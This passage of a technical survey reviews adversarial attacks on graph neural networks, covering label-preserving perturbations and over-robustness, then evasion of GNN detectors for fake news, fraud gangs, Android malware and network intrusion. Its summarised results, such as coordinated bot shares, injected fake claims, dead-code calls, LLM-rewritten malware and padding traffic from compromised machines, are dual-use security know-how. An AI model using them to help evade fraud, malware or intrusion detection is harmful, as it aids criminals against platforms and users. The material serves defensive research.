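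Whole-graph statistics suit this situation less well. Hussain and colleagues point out that comparing a clean graph with an altered one ignores natural growth, and they suggest using growth models or timestamped data. In ogbn-arxiv, for example, the test papers are newer than the training papers, so the two groups can differ in degree without any attack.

New nodes, whether real or fake, are harder to check because no trusted version of their edges exists. The operator needs a method that judges a single edge or node from the current graph. The operator could train a scorer like LEO on the trusted graph, where none of the positive examples come from an attacker. This should work better than training on the altered graph, as long as the new nodes resemble the old ones.

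| Check | What the defender needs | What the check identifies |
|---|---|---|
| comparison of edge lists | an earlier copy of the same nodes | every changed edge between old nodes |
| degree, clustering or homophily distribution | a clean graph to compare with | a shift in the graph as a whole |
| LEO's edge scores | the current graph | suspicious single edges |
| HideNSeek's final score | the list of attack edges | how well LEO separates them |

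### Whether the evidence still supports the old label

An unnoticed change may still alter the right answer. To measure how often this happens, one needs graphs in which the right answer is known after every change. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, a separate study from their work on adversarial training, generated such graphs at random. The model has three steps for each node:

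1. Toss a coin to pick one of two classes.
2. Draw 21 feature values from a bell curve centred on the class's average. The distance between the two averages is K standard deviations, so a larger K makes the features more informative.
3. Link the node to each node of its own class with probability p = 0.63% and to each node of the other class with probability q = 0.15%.

With 1,000 nodes, this gives about four links per node, as in Cora. Because the rules are known exactly, the best possible classifier is also known. This Bayes classifier picks the more probable class given the features, the edges and the labels of the other nodes. Gosch and colleagues use it as the reference for the correct answer.

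Its logic is simple. A link to a node of some class is p/q ≈ 4 times as likely if the new node belongs to that class. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the node's own class is therefore approximately

$$(\text{same-class links} - \text{other-class links})\cdot\ln\frac{p}{q} \;+\; \text{evidence from the features}$$

and each link is worth about 1.4. The evidence from the features averages K²/2, with a standard deviation of K. At K = 1 that is 0.5 on average, about a third of one link. Deleting a link within the class and adding one to the other class have the same effect, and Gosch and colleagues prove that a mixture of these two moves changes the reference's answer with the fewest edges.

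They then added links from each test node to nodes of the other class and recorded how often this changed the reference's answer. The table gives these percentages, along with the accuracy of the best classifier with and without edges.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, with edges | Answer changes after 1 added link | 3 links | As many as the node's degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
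| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

The last column uses Nettack's budget. At K = 1, an attacker who uses all of it changes the correct answer for 99.4% of the nodes. Even if all of a node's original neighbours belonged to its original class, it now has two more neighbours from the other class than from that one. In the formula, the edges count against the original class by about 2.8, and at K = 1 the features outweigh that for only about one node in a hundred. At K = 5, the features are informative enough to classify nearly every node without edges, so few answers change.

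The 99.4% applies to attackers who use the whole budget, and many attacks succeed with less. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, a single change made a GCN misclassify 29.6% of the Cora targets. If Cora behaved like the synthetic graphs at K = 1, one change would alter the correct answer for only about 9% of nodes, so most of these misclassifications would be real errors. With four changes, Nettack flipped 62.1% of the targets, while the correct answer changed for 66.6% of nodes in the synthetic graphs. The comparison is rough, partly because Ngo and colleagues deliberately included well-connected targets, but it suggests that success rates for one or two changes are a better measure of a model's faults than rates for larger budgets.

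Passing the tests from the start of this section doesn't guarantee that the true label survives. Gosch and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly picks one edge within each of two classes and swaps their endpoints. Each swap replaces two links within the classes with two links between them, and no node's degree changes. Repeated swaps turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one while D and Λ both stay at 0. The attacker can also preserve degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to link to others with a similar number of links, by swapping only edges whose endpoints have matching degrees. Homophily is harder to preserve exactly, but an attacker can link the target to nodes of the other class whose features resemble its own, and a large graph usually has enough of them.

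### Over-robustness

If altering the graph can change a node's correct label, a model that never changes its prediction is not ideal either. Gosch and colleagues define two kinds of failure for nodes that the model and a reference classifier label the same way on the clean graph. An adversarial example is an altered graph on which the model changes its prediction but the reference does not. An over-robust example is an altered graph on which the reference changes its prediction but the model does not.

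A model's robustness can be measured by counting the edge changes it withstands at each node, dividing by the node's degree and averaging over the nodes. Over-robustness is the share of this average that lies beyond the point where the true label has changed. For a GCN at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree, over-robustness was 30.3% under a weak attack that links the target to nodes of the other class with similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack, which looks for the model's weaknesses.

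A classifier that ignores the edges is the extreme case of over-robustness. It scores perfectly on the usual measure of robustness, but at K = 0.1 about 43% of that robustness was over-robustness. All the GNNs came close to this upper bound under the weak attack. GNNGuard's perfect result on Chameleon, where it deleted every edge, may also reflect over-robustness.

Real data has no reference classifier, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for a similar pattern. They linked Cora-ML papers to papers with similar features from one other class and counted how many links they could add before a GCN's prediction changed. Half of the papers with a single original citation kept their predicted class after more than ten such additions. A paper with one genuine link and ten links to another field should probably be harder to classify. Yet a few well-chosen changes can still alter a GCN's prediction.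 Ngo and colleagues found that strong attacks with at most five changes flipped the predictions for 88% of Cora targets with one link.

Adding label propagation, which spreads the known labels of training nodes along the edges, reduced the GCN's over-robustness at K = 0.5 from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering its accuracy. A GNN normally uses the training labels only to set its weights, so at test time it receives the features of a node's neighbours but not their known classes, which the reference classifier uses. Gosch and colleagues also prove that for a newly added node there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness as they define it, because the Bayes classifier is optimal for both.

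### What counts as the true label

In this argument the "true" label is the most probable class given the evidence. In the synthetic model, however, the coin toss fixes a node's class before it gets any links, so adding links later does not change the class. Similarly, a paper about neural networks with ten false citations to theory papers is still about neural networks, and a fraudster who befriends honest users is still a fraudster. Misclassifying such nodes harms the operator.

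The definition is still useful for judging models. If an attack would also fool the best possible classifier, no better GNN trained on the same data can prevent it. An operator would need other information, such as whether the citations are genuine. A success rate that includes such attacks overstates what a better model could prevent, but not what an attacker could achieve.

Editing features raises a different problem, because it can change the object a node represents. For example, a rewritten abstract may describe a paper on another subject, so even a reader with the full text might agree with the model's new prediction.

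The synthetic graphs also have only two classes and lack the few very well-connected nodes found in many real networks. Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with a second model that produces such hubs, and found that keeping the degree distribution intact had no effect on over-robustness. They also expect similar results on some real graphs, where most nodes have few links too. How far the percentages carry over to real graphs depends on how much the features reveal by themselves. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Cora, the best edge filter was 24 points more accurate than a classifier without edges. That is close to the 23-point gain on the synthetic graphs at K = 1, but the match may be a coincidence because Cora has seven classes.

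Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that noticeability is usually a proxy for whether the label has changed, but their study of defences limits only the number of changed edges. They leave out the degree test because degrees are one arbitrary property among many, it is unclear how they relate to a particular node's label, and the test hardly weakens attacks. They also want their results to be comparable with other work, most of which uses simple counts.

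Ordinary robustness is a reasonable way to compare defences. Gosch and colleagues found that when the attack is strong, it ranks models in the same order as the reference classifier does, though with weak attacks the order can change considerably. The absolute robustness numbers are less reliable. For attacks on single nodes, Mujkanovic and colleagues allow as many changes as the target has links, and at K = 1 that budget would change the true label of 55% of nodes.

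### Attacks that are meant to keep the label

In one of their 2018 experiments, Dai and colleagues could guarantee that the true label survived because they chose a task with a computable answer. A model had to classify random graphs by their number of connected components, which are parts of a graph with no path between them. Adding an edge inside a component doesn't change this number, so an attacker who adds only such edges can't change the true label. Any new misclassification is therefore the model's error. No similar rule shows which changes preserve the subject of a paper or the honesty of an account, so the method doesn't extend to most node classification.

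Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AHSG*, try to preserve the label on ordinary graphs with an evasion attack. They assume that the hidden vector a GCN computes for a node has a part that all nodes of its class share, which carries the meaning relevant to the label, and a part specific to the node. The attack has three steps:

1. Train a surrogate GCN and record the vectors after its first layer.
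2. Replace each node's vector with a weighted mixture of vectors from its own class. Choose the weights so that the second layer misclassifies the mixture, with a penalty for moving far from the original vector.
3. Use PGD to find edge changes, within the budget, that make the first layer produce vectors close to these mixtures.

A mixture of vectors from one class should keep the part they share, while their specific parts combine into something misleading. Yuan and colleagues tested this on the synthetic graphs described above, with K = 0.5. The table gives the GCN's accuracy and the percentage of nodes for which the Bayes classifier was right both before and after the attack. GraD is another gradient attack.

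| Attack | GCN accuracy | Reference still correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72.4 | 92.4 |
| GradArgmax | 63.2 | 80.2 |
| PGD | 60.7 | 83.2 |
| GraD | 59.3 | 78.3 |
| AHSG | 58.6 | 90.3 |

AHSG lowered the GCN's accuracy by 13.8 points and the reference's by 2.1, while PGD lowered them by 11.7 and 9.2 points, respectively. Much of PGD's damage may therefore come from changing the true labels, while most of AHSG's seems to come from the GCN's own errors.

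The reference depends only on a node's features and its neighbours' classes, so AHSG must have barely changed the balance of classes around most nodes. It could have done this by linking nodes to others of the same class that have misleading features, or by spreading its changes across many nodes.

On Cora, AHSG changed 10% of the edges and reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.3% to 64.6%, compared with 70.8% for PGD. There is no reference classifier for Cora, so we can conclude that the labels survived only if the assumption about hidden vectors holds. These vectors come from a GCN, the kind of model whose predictions the attack is meant to cast doubt on. If the GCN has learned poorly what papers in the same class have in common, a mixture that preserves what it learned may not preserve the papers' subjects.

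## What attackers can change in fraud, news, malware and network detection

Fraudsters, publishers of false stories, malware authors and network intruders profit when a detector fails, whereas few people would profit from making a model mislabel a paper in a citation graph, convenient as those graphs are for research. Researchers have built GNN detectors against all four groups because their activity leaves traces in shares, reviews, software calls and network connections.

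Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, questions how realistic many published attacks are, because a real adversary may not be able to change arbitrary edges. Bahi considers robustness a central concern in fraud and security, where the adversary is real, and a more theoretical one in some other fields. Kohli and Sikdar call modifying existing users, items or relationships "generally infeasible" in many real systems, but this is too strong for attackers who own an account, since they can usually add links from it.

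Attackers also avoid changes that would defeat their own purpose. An app without its malicious functions is no longer malware, and a fraudster who withdraws a false claim no longer has a fraud to hide. In these applications, the changes that would alter the true label are mostly ones the attacker does not want to make, whereas in a citation graph it is hard to tell which changes preserve a paper's true label.

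| Application | Features | Edges | New nodes | Change that would defeat the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fake news | texts of posts and accounts' histories | new shares from controlled accounts | new accounts | withdrawing the story |
| fraud gangs | contents of fake reviews, articles or claims | follow from shared users, products or dates | fake reviews, articles or claims | withdrawing the fraudulent item |
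| Android malware | code of the app's functions | calls that these functions make | new functions | removing code that does the harm |
| network intrusion | length and size of the attacker's own connections | new connections from compromised machines | new machines or outside addresses | stopping the malicious traffic |

In many of these cases the attacker can only add edges, and only at nodes they own. Let U be the set of owned nodes, including any new ones. The altered edge set E′ must then satisfy

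$$E \subseteq E', \qquad (u,v) \in E' \setminus E \;\Rightarrow\; u \in U \ \text{or}\ v \in U$$

The left-hand condition means that the attacker deletes no edges, and the right-hand condition means that every new edge has an owned node at one end. This is the attacker-node rule of Zügner and colleagues without deletions. In the toy graph, an attacker who owns only d can link it to the target, which lowers the margin to 0 but does not flip the prediction. The attacker can no longer cut the edge to n1, so they need a second account like d. Linking both to the target brings the margin to −0.33 and flips the prediction.

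Dai and colleagues deleted edges from a graph of financial transactions, but a fraudster usually cannot erase a payment that a bank has recorded.

### Accounts that can only add shares

Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*, attacked GNNs that classify news posts as real or fake. The nodes in their graph are Twitter users and news posts, and an edge connects a user to a post they shared. The attacker controls some accounts and can make them share more posts. Wang and colleagues ruled out deleting shares because the platform's database may keep a record of a share after the user removes it. They also kept all features fixed, reasoning that a few new shares barely change an account's history.

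These limits shrink the search. One of the two graphs, Politifact, has 276,277 users and 581 posts, so there are about 160 million possible shares. An attacker with 170 accounts can choose among only about 99,000 of them. The attacker knows the graph, the labels and the type of GNN, but not its weights, which stay fixed. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because social media data are public.

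Real campaigns use different kinds of accounts, so the study gave the attacker three. It picked them from existing users by their sharing history.

| Accounts | Users chosen for the role | Cost | Accounts, Politifact | New shares each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bots | one share | low | 100 | 1 |
| cyborgs (partly automated) | more than 10 shares | moderate | 50 | 3 |
| crowd workers (paid people) | more than 20 shares, all of real news | high | 20 | 5 |

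These limits allow 350 new shares in total, which is 0.03% of the edges in the graph but almost six for each of the 62 target posts. The study puts no price on an account or a share, so these limits are the only way it accounts for cost.

An account can influence a fake post's score directly by sharing the post or, if it has already shared it, indirectly by sharing real news. Suppose a fake post has a score of +1, where positive means fake, and only one account, with a score of 0, has shared it. If every real post has a score of −1 and the model takes plain averages in two layers, the fake post ends with a score of 0.5. After the account shares four real posts, the fake post's score is 0, and a fifth share takes it to −0.04, which flips the prediction to real.

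Wang and colleagues focused on indirect attacks because they are harder to notice. They adapted the reinforcement learning method that Dai and colleagues used, with one agent for each kind of account. The table gives the percentage of fake posts that three GNNs classified as real after an indirect attack. GAT is a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour.

| Attack | Politifact, GAT | Politifact, GCN | Politifact, GraphSAGE | Gossipcop, GAT | Gossipcop, GCN | Gossipcop, GraphSAGE |
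|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random shares | 14 | 45 | 13 | 6 | 28 | 25 |
| bots only | 17 | 82 | 16 | 14 | 45 | 23 |
| cyborgs only | 15 | 91 | 18 | 18 | 52 | 32 |
| crowd workers only | 8 | 86 | 13 | 16 | 42 | 28 |
| all three | 33 | 92 | 28 | 21 | 64 | 36 |

The GCN was by far the easiest to fool. The low rates for the other two models may partly reflect ordinary errors, because the rate counts every target post misclassified after the attack. Without an attack, the three models misclassified 13% to 20% of the Politifact posts. Against the GCN on Politifact, bots alone did nearly as well as all three groups together, so an attacker would gain little from paying people. When Wang and colleagues gave each group the same budget, crowd workers did best, as expected given that they had shared only real news.

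The same accounts can also make real news look fake. On Gossipcop the GCN misclassified 89% of the real target posts, compared with 22% under random shares.

Widely shared fake posts were harder to disguise. When the attack used ten crowd workers on the Politifact dataset, the GCN misclassified 30% of fake posts with fewer than ten shares, 15% of those with 10 to 99, and 6% of those with 100 or more. This kind of attack is therefore most useful before a story has spread.

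Direct attacks did not always beat indirect ones, unlike in the citation graphs. Wang and colleagues compared the two on fake posts with fewer than ten shares, using accounts that had shared mostly real news. Against GAT, direct attacks had a success rate 82% higher than indirect ones on Politifact and 148% higher on Gossipcop, but they did worse against the GCN and GraphSAGE. Direct shares also have the advantage of spreading the story, which the success rate doesn't measure.

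These results mean a platform can rely less on an account's good history as evidence of honesty. Wang and colleagues recommend watching what else the accounts connected to a suspicious post are sharing, because an indirect attack changes nothing at the post itself.

### Fraud gangs that insert several nodes together

Most injection attacks have one target or many unrelated ones. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, consider a group that inserts fake nodes to make a detector classify several of the group's fraudulent items as honest at once. The group sees the graph and some of the labels and trains a surrogate model, while the detector's weights stay fixed.

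Choi and colleagues built three graphs. In the first, nodes are news articles, and an edge joins two articles that several of the same users tweeted. In the second, nodes are Yelp reviews. In the third, nodes are claims from an anonymous insurance company, whose experts defined the edges. A gang is a set of fake articles tweeted by one user, a set of fake reviews by one user or about one product in the same month, or a set of fraudulent claims that the experts grouped.

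The number of fake nodes is limited to 5% of the number of gang items and their neighbours (20% for insurance), up to a cap. The average number of links per fake node must also stay below a fraction of the graph's average degree.

| | News articles | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
| fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| average gang in the test set | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
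| average number of fake nodes per gang | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| average number of new links per gang | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |
| type of features | continuous | continuous | discrete |

The gangs insert three to five fake nodes for every item they want to hide. This may be easy with spam reviews, but in insurance each fake node is another false claim, which needs its own paperwork and could itself arouse suspicion. The experiment measures only whether the original items pass as honest, not whether the detector flags the new ones.

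The attack, MonTi, uses a neural network to choose the features and links of all the fake nodes at once. Fake nodes may also link to each other, and some can have more links than others. The table shows the percentage of gang items that each model classified as honest. The surrogate was a GCN in every case. CARE-GNN, PC-GNN and GAGA are GNNs designed for fraud detection.

| Victim | News, no attack | News, MonTi | Reviews, no attack | Reviews, MonTi | Claims, no attack | Claims, MonTi |
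|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 46.7 | 92.6 | 87.1 | 92.2 | 27.7 | 99.5 |
| CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 88.4 | 29.8 | 55.6 | 16.4 | 18.6 |
| PC-GNN | 55.6 | 89.4 | 59.1 | 94.2 | 16.2 | 19.8 |
| GAGA | 21.7 | 41.3 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 15.7 | 27.3 |

The detectors missed many of these items before the attack, so an attacker has less to gain than in a citation graph. The GCN missed 87% of the fake reviews even without an attack, so its result on that graph hardly measures the attack's effect.

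CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select neighbours by their similarity to the node, which protected them on the insurance graph but not on the news graph. Choi and colleagues point out that discrete features, as in the insurance data, leave an attacker fewer choices, but that can't fully explain the protection, because the GCN misclassified almost every fraudulent claim on the same graph. GAGA was the most robust overall. It combines neighbours in groups based on their known labels, so it treats fake nodes as unlabelled.

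Larger gangs did better. The next table splits the news results by the number of nodes in the gang and its immediate neighbourhood.

| Gang and neighbours | CARE-GNN, no attack | CARE-GNN, MonTi | GAGA, no attack | GAGA, MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | 48.0 | 58.7 | 16.4 | 28.0 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3 | 83.4 | 11.6 | 28.0 |
| more than 1,000 | 55.0 | 98.7 | 28.7 | 56.1 |

Choi and colleagues see this as evidence that large gangs are especially dangerous. Part of the difference comes from the budget, though, because their formula gives the smallest gangs one fake node and the largest at least 50. It is unclear whether large gangs would still have an advantage with the same number of fake nodes as small ones.

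Attackers can do much of the damage without carefully designed features. When Choi and colleagues gave the fake articles the features of randomly chosen real ones, CARE-GNN still misclassified 78.2% of the gang's items, compared with 88.8% under the full attack in the same test. With random links and optimised features, it misclassified 79.6%. Copying features weakened the attack more against GAGA, where the misclassification rate fell from 43.7% to 25.7%. Because the copied features come from real articles, these results are less open to the objection that no text could produce the vectors.

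The attack also changed the three fraud detectors' error rates on other test nodes by less than 0.1 points, so an operator who monitored overall accuracy would not notice it.

The weakest part of the simulation is that it lets attackers choose edges freely. In the Yelp graph, two reviews share an edge if the same user wrote them, if they give the same product the same number of stars, or if they are about the same product and date from the same month. A new review therefore gets edges to every review in the groups it joins. Its author can choose the product, the rating and the account, but cannot link it to only one review in a group.

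In the news graph, accounts that share a fake article and two real ones strengthen the connection between the two real ones, so this kind of injection would also change existing edges. Choi and colleagues kept only the 5% or so of edges with the most engagement, so a new article would need many users in common with an old one to get an edge. An attack that followed these rules would have to choose which accounts share which articles, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of choosing edges directly.

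Real fraud graphs have several kinds of edge. Bahi notes that a shared device is stronger evidence of collusion than a single payment. A shared-device edge is probably also harder for an attacker to create, since sending money to a stranger is easier than using the stranger's phone. Choi and colleagues treat all edges as the same kind and leave graphs with several kinds to future work.

### Programs that have to keep working

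Some Android malware detectors represent an app as a function call graph, in which each node is a function and each directed edge is a call from one function to another. The model then makes one prediction for the whole graph. Malware authors control nearly everything in this graph because they wrote the app. The exceptions are Android's own functions, which they can call but not change.

In *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) study an attacker who has to produce a working app. They argue that the attacker cannot remove nodes (functions) or edges (calls), because the app might stop working. Adding isolated functions would not help either, because code analysis can find and discard them and many detectors look only at calls. The attacker can therefore only add calls, and these must have no effect when the app runs.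 In their attack, BagAmmo, the added calls never execute.

The attacker does not know how the detector builds its graph and sees only whether the detector labels the app benign or malicious. Some detectors merge all functions of one class, package or larger family into a single node, so adding a function call may create a new edge in one detector's graph but only repeat an existing edge in another's.

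Allowing attackers only to add calls restricts them little. One of the detectors in the study, MaMaDroid, uses the proportion of each package's calls that go to each other package. Suppose a package makes ten calls, four of them to a package that sends text messages. Adding 30 calls to other packages lowers that proportion from 40% to 10% without removing any of the original calls.

Li and colleagues tested BagAmmo with over 44,000 apps on 32 target models, which used MaMaDroid, another method called APIGraph, or a GCN. Its average success rate was above 99.9%. A few dozen queries were usually enough, and with several hundred it could add fewer calls. Queries are the main risk to the attacker, since a defender could raise an alarm when one user submits unusually many apps.

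Detectors that don't use GNNs seem to have this weakness too. Song, Xie and Feng used a tool called FCGHunter to attack malware detectors that rely on call graphs. It succeeded in 87.9% of attempts on average over 40 scenarios. It succeeded every time against a detector built on AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that doesn't use a neural network. The best earlier attack on that detector had succeeded less than 24% of the time.

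Newer detectors use a language model to compute features for each function from its code, which gives attackers another target. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy could fall by over 60% when a language model rewrote the malicious code to look different but was meant to keep its behavior the same. The models in this study classify malware by family, so an error does not necessarily mean that the app passes as harmless.

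The study works with actual code because nobody can reliably turn an altered vector back into a program. Fake papers had the same problem, since the best vectors matched no readable text. An altered program can at least be tested to see whether it still works. The language model may not preserve a program's behaviour even when told to, and Tran and colleagues do not claim that their rewrites are guaranteed to, so an attacker would have to check each one.

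Rewriting can also safely remove parts of the graph. Merging two functions into one removes a node and the call between them, yet the program can behave exactly as before. Li and colleagues' ban on deletions is therefore a cautious choice that isn't needed to keep the app working. The program's author must still preserve the effect of the calls to Android functions that carry out the attack, so those calls are the hardest to remove.

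Malware detectors may also fail without a deliberate attack on the GNN. The four GNN designs that Tran and colleagues trained were 92% to 95% accurate on ordinary test data, but only 55% to 59% accurate on a benchmark of apps that differed from the training data. Adding rewritten versions of the malware to the training data helped somewhat. For example, adding versions with rewritten functions raised the accuracy of one design, GIN, from 57.8% to 61.0% on this benchmark. High accuracy on a standard test set may therefore overstate how well such a detector handles new malware.

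### Compromised machines that add traffic

A network intrusion detector examines connections between computers. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) uses a detector in which nodes are network endpoints and each edge is a recorded connection, or flow. The features belong to the edges and describe each flow's duration, size and number of packets. The model, E-GraphSAGE, classifies each flow as harmless or malicious.

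Galli and colleagues assume that the attacker has taken over a machine inside a company's network. The attacker can make the machine open connections, but cannot edit features directly because they cannot reach the systems that record the flows and build the graph. They also have no training data and never see the detector's predictions. Galli and colleagues focus on changes to the graph's structure, and cite several studies in which GNN detectors withstood changes to traffic features fairly well.

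They tested three additions, all at test time:

- ordinary connections from compromised machines to randomly chosen ones,
- malicious connections from compromised machines to randomly chosen ones,
- ordinary traffic from endpoints that were not in the graph before.

The detectors were trained on two public collections of recorded traffic, CTU-13 and TON-IoT, with one model for each type of malware or attack. They did very well on unaltered traffic, with an average F1 score (which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms) of 0.959 on CTU-13 and 0.994 on TON-IoT.

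Adding ordinary connections reduced detection the most. The model detected all of the Menti botnet's malicious flows in unaltered traffic, but an average of 2.7% across attacks that added 1 to 20 connections. Since E-GraphSAGE describes a machine by combining its flows, harmless connections make an infected machine look more normal. If one of a machine's two flows is malicious, adding 20 ordinary connections reduces the malicious share from 1 in 2 to 1 in 22. The model may also have learned that machines infected with Menti send almost only malicious traffic.

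Malicious connections hide an attack less well. Adding a few lowered the detection rate, but beyond a certain number the rate often rose again, because many malicious flows from one place form a pattern that the model detects. An intruder who wants to spread to many machines has to make many such connections, which can make the intrusion easier to detect.

New endpoints had little effect until the attacker had added more than 100. One fake node was often enough on citation graphs, but those fake papers had optimised features and linked directly to the target or its neighbours. The new endpoints in this study produced only ordinary traffic. An intruder also has to control or contact each new endpoint.

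Galli and colleagues propose a defence that uses these limits. They take harmless flows from the training data, keep their features, and move them to endpoints that have very few connections. The model trains first on the original data, then on data with a growing number of these moved flows. Detection of Menti under attack with ordinary connections rose from 2.7% to 92.6%. On unaltered CTU-13 traffic, the average F1 score rose from 0.959 to 0.962, but precision fell from 0.980 to 0.974, so a slightly larger share of alarms were false.

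None of the models trained this way detected everything, and the gains varied by type of attack. The moved flows also closely resemble the ordinary connections that the attackers added in the test. Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks similar to the training examples. They did not test an intruder who knew about the defence.

### How close the tests come to real systems

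The success rates in these studies come from tests on recorded data, with detectors that the researchers set up themselves. Some attackers do coordinate or disguise their work in practice. Wang and colleagues cite evidence of bots and coordinated groups in misinformation campaigns, and Choi and colleagues cite findings that fraud increasingly comes from organised gangs. Bahi writes that malware authors restructure their code to evade detectors that use graphs. Such attackers are not necessarily computing the best edge to add, though, so this evidence does not show how well the optimised attacks would work against a detector in daily use.

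The studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows. A campaign could plausibly reconstruct much of a news-sharing graph from public posts. MonTi's attacker has the whole graph and some of the labels, which is harder to accept for insurance because an outsider does not have the company's claims or the rules its experts use to link them. An employee might have that access. In the malware study, the attacker needs only the detector's yes-or-no answers, and in the intrusion study the attacker does not need even those.

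The studies also don't measure the money or effort an attack takes. They limit the number of accounts, fake nodes, calls or connections, but a malware author can add a function call easily and at almost no expense, while a false insurance claim may require a doctor's cooperation. For most of these attackers, getting caught is probably worse than the expense or effort of making the change. An intruder whose extra connections attract attention may lose access to the whole network, although a social media campaign that loses a bot can register another.
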